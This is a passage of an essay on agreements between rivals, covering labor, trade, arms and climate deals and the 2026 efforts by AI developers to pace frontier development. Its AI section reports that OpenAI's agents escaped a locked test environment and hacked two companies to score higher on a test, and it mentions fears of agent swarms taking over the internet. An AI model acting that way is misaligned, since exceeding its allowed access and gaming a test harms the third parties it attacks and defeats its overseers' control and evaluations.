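The ILO has no comparable power over its members. It writes conventions, but each country decides which ones to ratify. Its experts review countries' reports and can criticize violations publicly, and it gives governments technical help. Its constitution also lets it recommend stronger action against a member that ignores the findings of a formal inquiry, but other countries then decide for themselves what to do. It has used that provision only twice, against Myanmar in 2000 over forced labor and against Belarus in 2023 over the repression of unions.

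In the 2011 version of their study, Davies and Vadlamannati found that countries that had ratified two core conventions on union rights had better labor laws but worse practice. Some governments may have passed laws to please foreign critics and then ignored them. Ratification may also have encouraged unions to report more violations, which would make practice look worse.

The ILO's success with matches shows that it could spread a standard when compliance was cheap and easy to check. Union rights are harder to enforce because they can raise labor costs permanently and an employer can violate them by quietly firing an organizer. Later schemes tried to give someone outside the country the means to reward compliance or punish violations, which the ILO lacked.

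### Cambodia's extra textile quota

In 1999, the United States limited clothing imports from Cambodia, as it did with many other countries. Under an agreement signed that year, it offered to raise Cambodia's quotas by up to 14% a year if conditions in the factories substantially complied with labor law. The two governments later extended the agreement to 2004 and raised the maximum bonus to 18%. The ILO sent inspectors into the factories, so the United States did not have to rely only on the Cambodian government or the factory owners for information.

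The bonus was a side payment to the whole country, so each factory had a reason to let the others pay for improvements. The Cambodian government partly solved this problem by allowing only factories that took part in the inspections to export under the quotas. Working conditions improved during these years, and the industry's workforce grew to more than 200,000. Inspectors found less progress on union rights and excessive overtime than on simpler matters such as paying wages correctly.

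The worldwide system of textile quotas ended in January 2005, which made the bonus worthless. The factories did not simply return to their earlier practices, partly because foreign brands valued the inspections and the government kept them compulsory. But in 2006 the ILO program stopped publicly naming factories that broke the rules, and it did not resume until 2014. Inspections also did little to protect workers from the state. In January 2014, security forces shot and killed at least four people during garment workers' protests for a higher minimum wage.

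### The Bangladesh Accord

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed on April 24, 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. Brands had been paying for factory audits in Bangladesh for years, but an auditor's client could ignore a bad report. A brand that insisted on costly repairs also risked paying more for its clothes than its competitors did.

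Within weeks, brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding five-year agreement that more than 200 companies eventually joined. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published their reports. Factory owners had to make repairs by set deadlines, and brands had to make sure the owners could afford them. If an owner refused, every member had to stop buying from that factory, so the owner could not sell to a less demanding member instead.

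The unions could also take a brand to arbitration. They did so twice, and one brand agreed in a settlement to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had nothing comparable in its early years.

By 2018, factories had corrected more than 80% of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many had missed their deadlines. They had installed fire doors, removed locks from exits and strengthened weak columns. No disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza has since occurred in the industry, but this is weaker evidence of the Accord's effect than the repairs are, because such collapses were rare before the Accord too.

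The agreement covered safety but not pay. Bangladesh raised the minimum wage for garment workers by 77% in late 2013, after large protests, so comparing wages before and after Rana Plaza gives weak evidence of the Accord's effect. A randomized trial by the economist Laura Boudreau gives better evidence about enforcement by foreign buyers, though it involved a separate group of mostly North American brands. In 84 Bangladeshi factories, she tested what happened when the brands enforced a legal requirement for safety committees. Compliance rose and some safety measures improved slightly, with no detectable loss of wages or jobs. Enforcing that one rule was evidently not expensive enough to hurt the workers it protected, but major structural repairs cost far more.

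### Complaints against individual factories in Mexico

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since July 2020, allows a government to act against a single factory. Mexican unions had often signed contracts with employers without consulting the workers, which helped keep wages low. If the United States believes a Mexican factory is denying workers the right to organize or bargain, it can ask Mexico to investigate and can delay the final settlement of customs duties on the factory's goods. Mexico normally has 45 days to finish its review. If the violation continues, the factory can lose its tariff benefits, and repeat offenders can lose access to the American market.

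The United States first used the procedure in May 2021, over a contract vote at a General Motors truck plant in Silao. Workers rejected the old contract in a new vote that August, elected an independent union in February 2022 and soon won an 8.5% raise. By early 2025, the United States had opened more than 30 cases. Many ended with new elections, back pay or the reinstatement of fired workers.

A threat to penalize one factory is more credible than a threat to penalize a whole country, because it does not hurt employers who obey the law and disrupts trade less. But the procedure covers only certain industries, reaches few workplaces, and depends on the American government's willingness to use it. Mexico can also bring a case against an American workplace only in much narrower circumstances than the United States can against a Mexican one. In 2024, a panel rejected an American complaint about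 the San Martín mine, ruling that it had no jurisdiction.

### Europe narrows its supply-chain law

The European Union attempted something much broader in 2024 with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which required large companies to look for human rights and environmental harms in their operations and supply chains, and to prevent or end them. It applied to European companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual revenue above €450 million, and to foreign companies with that much revenue in the EU. National authorities could fine violators, and victims could sue for damages under common European rules.

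Before the law took effect, companies said it would put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, and some governments that had backed it changed their position. The United States and Qatar warned that it could disrupt their gas exports to Europe. The EU postponed the law in 2025 and agreed that December to restrict it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and revenue above €1.5 billion. The revision, which became law in early 2026, also removed the common rules on damages and the duty to adopt climate plans, capped fines at 3% of worldwide revenue, and delayed compliance until July 2029.

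The EU market is large enough to make a threat of exclusion or fines credible, so a lack of power does not explain the retreat. The match ban covered one ingredient that was easy to test for and cheap to replace. Companies covered by the European law had to look for many kinds of harm among suppliers they might never have dealt with directly, and they could not comply by making a single repair or substitution. Opponents therefore had a strong argument about the law's cost years before anyone could measure its benefits.

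## Agreements that collapsed, and why

The European Union weakened its supply-chain law before any company had to comply with it. Other agreements worked for years and then collapsed. This section starts with how often members leave, because the famous failures can make collapse look like the normal outcome of agreements between rivals.

### How often agreements fail

Governments rarely leave treaties. From 1945 to 2010, they ratified multilateral treaties 74,255 times, according to Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, but there were only 572 cases of one country leaving while the others stayed, or fewer than eight per thousand ratifications. After a country left, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years than Schmidt would otherwise have expected.

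Exits from international organizations are rare too. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The country later returned in about half of these cases.

Both counts miss some important failures. Schmidt's excludes treaties between two countries, such as New START, and treaties that all the members ended together. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas include only organizations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, and they found most of their cases through news reports. Neither count includes governments that stay in an agreement while breaking it. Low exit rates are weak evidence of restraint, because many treaties require only what their members were already doing. The total also depends heavily on what researchers count. *Principled and Pragmatic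 Exit*, which covers treaties registered from 1919 to 2019, found more than 4,800 withdrawals.

Price-fixing cartels are a harder test, because each member can profit by secretly undercutting the others and none can ask a court to enforce the deal. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted seven years or more. Antitrust action ended almost 80% of them. Six broke up mainly because members cheated, and others because outside producers took their customers. For example, the Chinese share of the world vitamin B6 market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993.

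These cartels operated for a combined 654 years. Each year on average, about one in eight ended, but only about one in 50 ended for reasons other than antitrust action. The one-in-50 figure is probably too low, because a cartel that falls apart within months seldom attracts investigators. The data also leave out legal cartels and undetected ones, which may have lasted longer.

Some of the cartels that antitrust authorities ended were already failing. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, under indictment for fixing vitamin prices, gave evidence about a second cartel, this one in methionine, a feed additive. That cartel already had little effect on prices because Monsanto had refused to join and was competing with it. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a third cartel, whose two members controlled their whole market.

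Levenstein and Suslow also found that cartels were less likely to break up if they compensated members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and more likely to break up if they retaliated against cheats. The threat of retaliation may still deter cheating. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so the cartels that retaliate are those already in trouble. Cartels also tended to break up when a member was close to bankruptcy, as one would expect, since such a company gives little weight to later rounds.

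### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning larger battleships at great expense. In February 1922 they signed the Washington naval treaty with France and Italy. It allowed the United States and Britain equal battleship fleets, Japan three fifths as much tonnage, and France and Italy about a third. The five countries agreed to start almost no new battleships for ten years. They also agreed to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of old and unfinished ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*.

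Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60% because its naval planners assumed an attacking fleet had to be about one and a half times as strong as the defending one. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, and at 60% it would be 1.67 times. Japan accepted the lower figure after the United States and Britain agreed to limit the defenses of their bases in the western Pacific, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains.

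Some Japanese officers thought this was a good deal, because the United States could easily have outbuilt Japan in an open race. Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, called it "a treaty to restrict the other parties", according to *Washington Naval Treaty*. Other officers never accepted the lower ratio.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could have. All five navies soon built cruisers close to the maximum size. Talks on closing this gap failed in Geneva in 1927. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. Japan got about 70% of the American tonnage in these ships overall but only 60% in heavy cruisers. The deal caused outrage in Japan, and a nationalist shot the prime minister that November.

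By 1934 opponents of the Washington treaty had forced many of its supporters out of the Japanese navy. That December, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. It demanded the same naval limit as the United States and Britain, and walked out of a new conference when they refused. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

Japan also cheated. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, calls the cheating extensive, and several Japanese cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit. But Japan ended the agreement openly, and the cheating did not cause the collapse. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, blames a system that was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". Germany, for example, was not a party to the Washington treaty.

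### Coffee quotas

Coffee growers are in the same trap as Olson's firms: they all want a higher price, but their combined output drives it down. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting countries accepted quotas, which members tightened when prices were low and relaxed or suspended when prices were high.

The rich importing countries made the quotas work by joining the agreement. Their customs officers turned away coffee from member countries unless a certificate showed it was within the exporter's quota. This helped raise the price importers paid, but the United States accepted it because it feared that poverty among coffee growers would spread communism in Latin America after the Cuban revolution.

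Exporters could sell as much as they liked to countries outside the agreement, including the Soviet Union and its allies. A country with 140 bags to sell and a quota of 100 could sell the other 40 to outsiders at whatever price it could get. In the 1980s outsiders often paid far less than members did, which angered American coffee companies. Smugglers brought some of the cheap coffee back into member countries.

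The members also disagreed about how to divide the quotas. Buyers increasingly wanted the mild coffees of Central America and Colombia, but Brazil held about 30% of the quotas and refused to give up any. The United States, less worried about communism by then, backed the Central American exporters and demanded an end to the discounts. The talks failed, and members suspended the quotas in July 1989 and never restored them. The average world price fell from $1.16 a pound in 1988 to 72 cents in 1990 and 53 cents in 1992.

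### The Kyoto Protocol

The coffee agreement had customs officers to enforce it, but a member of the Kyoto Protocol could escape its penalty by leaving. The 1997 protocol set limits on industrialized countries' greenhouse gas emissions that were supposed to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, over 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China, which became the world's largest emitter around 2006, had no limits. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

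Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. If a country with a limit of 100 emitted 120, its next limit would fall by 26. But governments negotiated the limits for each period themselves, so the country could hold out for a next limit of 126, which the penalty would only bring back to 100. It could also leave the protocol with a year's notice. Scott Barrett pointed out such weaknesses in *Environment and Statecraft* in 2003, before the protocol took effect.

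Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level. A Liberal government ratified the protocol in 2002 but did little to meet the target. The Conservatives, who took office in 2006, said it was out of reach. By 2009 emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level. In December 2011 the government announced that Canada would leave, saying it would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on other countries' emission allowances. Canada left a year later without paying anything. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but refused new limits after 2012. The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced it and lets each country set its own targets.

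### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks face a similar problem when they try to reduce the emissions they finance. If one bank refuses to lend to a coal mine, another can take the business. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021 with UN backing, had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050, meaning the economy would add no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than it removed. Each bank set its own interim targets and reported its own progress. The alliance could expel a bank that failed to report, but Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, found no clear penalty for missing a target.

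In 2022 some American banks threatened to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) over legal risks and the prospect of stricter rules on fossil fuels. That year, 19 Republican state attorneys general began investigating large American banks, as Climate Home reports. In June 2024 House Republicans attacked what they called "decarbonization collusion", according to Trellis' *With the NZBA in limbo, banks risk zombie net zero targets*. Goldman Sachs left that December, a month after Donald Trump won the presidency. The other five of the six largest American banks left within weeks, followed by large Canadian and Japanese banks.

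In April 2025 the remaining members dropped the requirement to follow a path that would limit warming to 1.5 °C, according to Market Forces' *NZBA waters down ambition amid worsening outlook* (2025). The alliance still closed that October after a vote of its members. Jessop (2025) notes in *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust rules. The departing banks gave no official reason, so we can't tell how much they feared a lawsuit and how much they wanted to please the new administration.

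### Causes and warning signs

Most of these agreements had more than one weakness. The table lists the causes separately and includes a warning sign that people could have seen at the time.

| Cause | Example | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| A member rejects its share | Japan and the naval ratio | Supporters of the treaty lost their posts in the navy |
| Competition moves to something without a limit | Cruisers after 1922 | Navies ordered large cruisers soon after signing |
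| Outsiders gain from members' restraint | Cheap coffee for non-members | The gap between the two prices widened |
| Members cheat undetected | Soviet biological weapons | The treaty had no inspectors |
| A new government dislikes the agreement | Canada and Kyoto | Emissions were far above the target before the election |
| The leader withdraws its support | The United States and coffee | Its fear of communism, the original motive, was fading |

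These signs are easier to recognize in hindsight, and many agreements survive them. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, about 90% of threats to leave an international organization are not carried out. Members often make these threats to bargain. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, but it stayed after winning lower costs. A threat is a better warning when the member has already failed to get what it wants by other means.

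Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that countries losing power are more likely to leave than rising countries, even though rising countries want larger shares and so seem more likely to dispute them. Declining countries leave because their bargaining position will be worse later, while rising countries can wait. Japan partly fits this pattern. By 1934 it had built nearly up to its limits and the United States had not, but Congress had just voted to catch up. A formula that adjusts shares automatically might prevent some of these disputes, but the members would first have to agree on it, which the mackerel countries have never managed.

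Unlike the other causes, undetected cheating may not end an agreement, because members have no reason to leave over a breach they don't know about. The Biological Weapons Convention remained in force throughout the secret Soviet program, so an agreement's survival is poor evidence that its members are complying.

Losing a leader endangers an agreement but does not always end it. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years, but the organization still exists. Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* examines cases from 1945 to 2024 in which the United States stopped supporting an international institution, and finds that some institutions decayed while others proved robust. The coffee agreement was especially vulnerable because the United States was also its members' largest customer, and quotas are hard to enforce if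 the largest customer will buy from anyone.

### What the agreements achieved while they lasted

A temporary agreement can be worth having even if it ends in betrayal. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), ten rounds of mutual restraint followed by a surprise breach leave the victim with 30, compared with 11 if both sides had raced in all eleven rounds. The victim would regret the agreement only if the breach did lasting damage, for example if it won the rival a prize that ended the game.

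Under the naval treaty, members built very few new battleships for about 15 years. The United States commissioned none between 1923 and 1941. Some of this restraint would have happened anyway, since Congress was reluctant to pay for a larger navy. Hall argues that the treaties also let Britain give up its naval supremacy to the United States with little friction. Critics reply that the restraint left the American and British navies with old ships when war came, but the treaty had limited Japan's battleships too. Japan began building the battleship Yamato, nearly twice the old maximum size, only after the limits had expired.

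The coffee quotas probably raised growers' incomes, but the fall in prices after 1989 overstates the effect because exporters were also selling off stocks they had built up under the quotas. Coffee drinkers paid for any gain through higher prices.

The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that countries with Kyoto limits emitted about 7% less within their borders than they otherwise would have. But those countries also imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere, and the emissions from everything they consumed did not fall. The protocol also encouraged the European Union to start a carbon market in 2005, and that market outlasted Kyoto's limits.

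The banking alliance achieved the least. Sastry and colleagues compared European banks inside and outside the alliance and found that members did not cut lending to the industries they had targeted. Their main estimate rules out a reduction of more than 2.6%. The members' borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their emissions. The alliance left behind published guidance, which UNEP FI, the UN's finance initiative for the environment, says helped banks set more than 500 targets for particular industries. According to Trellis, nearly all the banks that left appear to be keeping their own net-zero pledges, so their exit may have changed little.

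The banking alliance may even have done harm. Truzaar Dordi, a climate finance researcher, said in Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025) that its real purpose was to delay regulation, and that banks routinely cited their membership when regulators or shareholders pressed them on climate. He thought its collapse might speed up regulation by discrediting the voluntary alternative. The alliance's motives are hard to prove, and there is little sign yet of faster regulation in the United States, where politicians had attacked the banks for doing too much on climate.

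## What AI developers and governments tried to agree on in 2026

The AI companies' attempts at restraint in 2026 also began with a withdrawal. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That promise did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it on February 24, 2026.

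### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they were dangerous. By the time slower laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to provide some safeguards that more capable models would need, such as security that could keep out the best state hackers.

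Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributed the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but added that this situation had not yet arisen. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

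Anthropic replaced its old promise with new ones that depend on its rivals. The first two rows of the table cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
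| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one lacks strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others and describes the situation in which a race is most dangerous. Anthropic is behaving like a player in an assurance game who will hold back if others do, but not alone. One careless rival releases it from any duty to delay, and Anthropic decides for itself whether a rival is careless.

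### From a conditional pause to a speed limit

On June 4, Anthropic made a broader conditional offer in *When AI builds itself*, where it warned that AI systems might become able to design their own successors. Anthropic wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" its own work if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. Such a pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

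Anthropic cited the INF Treaty as evidence that rivals can build a verification system. But it noted that such systems had taken decades to develop, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

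By the end of July 28, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The signers included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The total reached 1,324 within days, according to Willison (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that employees were defying their employers, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI.

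In September, company leaders began to call for a slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws also urged the labs to coordinate on pacing.

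Amodei (2026) proposed the most detailed plan in mid-September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models are capable enough to study, and he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

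Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China.

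ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei divided the third step into agreements of increasing difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before a model's release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be harder still. Amodei compared this to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side with a deterrent.

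Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, also responded favorably to the plan. None of them committed to a particular speed.

### What competitors may legally agree on

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements among competitors to limit output are among the most suspect. A joint limit on how fast companies improve their products could look like an agreement to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the pause Anthropic had suggested.

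An agreement to limit competition may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule against competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The argument that competition makes AI unsafe sounds similar and might also fail in court.

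Other kinds of cooperation are easier to defend. Courts have long allowed competitors to write safety standards together if the process is fair and the standards are not a cover for excluding rivals. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law that restricts them all. Sharing test methods is fairly safe legally, but agreeing to cap the speed of research is not.

The companies' leaders seemed to disagree about whether they needed an antitrust exemption. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or for legislation before addressing safety. Both can be right, because Amodei's second step includes limits on speed, which companies would have to agree on, while a company can admit evaluators or improve its own safeguards without an agreement.

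The government can take companies to court over an illegal agreement, and customers who lose money because of it can sue for three times their losses. A class action filed on September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, made that second risk more apparent. A promise by officials not to prosecute would not stop private lawsuits, so companies that want full protection need an act of Congress. Cigarette manufacturers asked for similar protection before Congress banned their commercials.

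The Trump administration opposed any slowdown. Axios reported that in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on the grounds that China would not join one.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

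1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

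The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but the accord created no new legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord goes further than the chemical industry's original Responsible Care program, in which nobody outside a company checked its work. Like that program, though, it lets companies choose their own targets. A company could satisfy all four layers while developing more capable models as fast as it can, because the accord covers safety management and does not directly limit the pace of development.

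### Evaluators inside the companies

The promise of outside evaluators led to the most concrete action. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

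In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Amodei had intended evaluators to check training processes as well as finished models, because a company could break a promise to slow down long before it released anything. He likened them to supervisors stationed inside banks. The new arrangements are weaker than bank supervision, since a bank supervisor works for an authority that can penalize the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds.

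Outside evaluation can still work when evaluators can't publish everything they see. New START's inspectors counted warheads under covers, and an evaluator could confirm that a company kept a promise without revealing how it trains its models. But evaluators need to know what the promise was, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to stay below a particular speed. For now, evaluators can report on safety practices and incidents. METR is well placed to compare the two companies, but its access to them doesn't extend to their other competitors.

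### How to measure a limit

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five elements for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace progress at the frontier in general and set a speed limit to keep AI from reaching full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, his company had said the world should have the option of a temporary pause.

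On November 30, Altman and Brockman suggested that AI labs agree on another kind of limit, on how far their systems may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

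Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gave the words that actually followed the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the last two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A lower score means better prediction, so an agreement might bar companies from going below a certain score until they had proved their safeguards.

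Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model can calculate. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A model can learn to write software or carry out long tasks this way without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Navies similarly turned to building large cruisers after agreeing to limit battleships.

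A cap on the computing power used for training, another obvious option, could miss models that advance the frontier. Kaplan reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A cap at that level would not have stopped those models.

Kaplan works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which has an interest in how any limit is defined. Still, he published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate on the measure. The two companies are now arguing about what to limit, which is some progress, but they have not agreed on a measure or a number. Bank regulators had a similar problem with risk weights and eventually added a simpler limit as a backstop. AI companies could likewise combine several measures, so that a company that gamed one would still be limited by another.

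### China's part

Bessent's objection assumes that China would keep going if American companies stopped. This is a strong argument against a long pause by American companies alone, but much weaker against the proposals that Anthropic and Amodei made. Anthropic's June offer applied only if developers in several countries verifiably stopped. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on exports of AI chips to China while the two governments negotiate. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. Whether that is true depends on how large the American lead is and how long the slowdown lasts.

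China's government has presented itself as a supporter of international AI governance. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization and called for a balance between development and security, but this fell short of offering to slow down Chinese developers. Some Chinese observers doubted Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that only days before its June call, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

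The two governments took a small step in September 2026, when the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in his November essay. A hotline may help contain an accident, but it places no limits on either country. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, nine years before they signed SALT I.

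### The critics

Others also suspect that the leading companies want protection from competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. If everyone slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

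This doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, since a leader who fears a disaster would also prefer a slowdown that preserves the lead. How a company responds to binding rules is better evidence of its sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

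Other critics think the companies should stop. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned in September and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". In November, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The organizers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The center says more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

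Anthropic had answered this objection in June, writing that a single lab could pause immediately but that this would mainly change which lab was in front. The answer is plausible for a long pause, because several companies are close behind. It is less convincing for a short delay to fix a known problem, and OpenAI had shown that such delays are possible.

### Did anyone slow down?

OpenAI briefly paused parts of its frontier-model development without waiting for its rivals, but it did so in response to a security failure, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a "generational leap", days before Pachocki warned about scaling at maximum speed. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which may ease pressure from investors but does not limit its research.

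On June 12 the US Commerce Department forced another delay by using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers could not use the models for 19 days, but Anthropic could still develop new ones. The administration rejects a pause, but it was willing to hold back a product when it saw a security risk.

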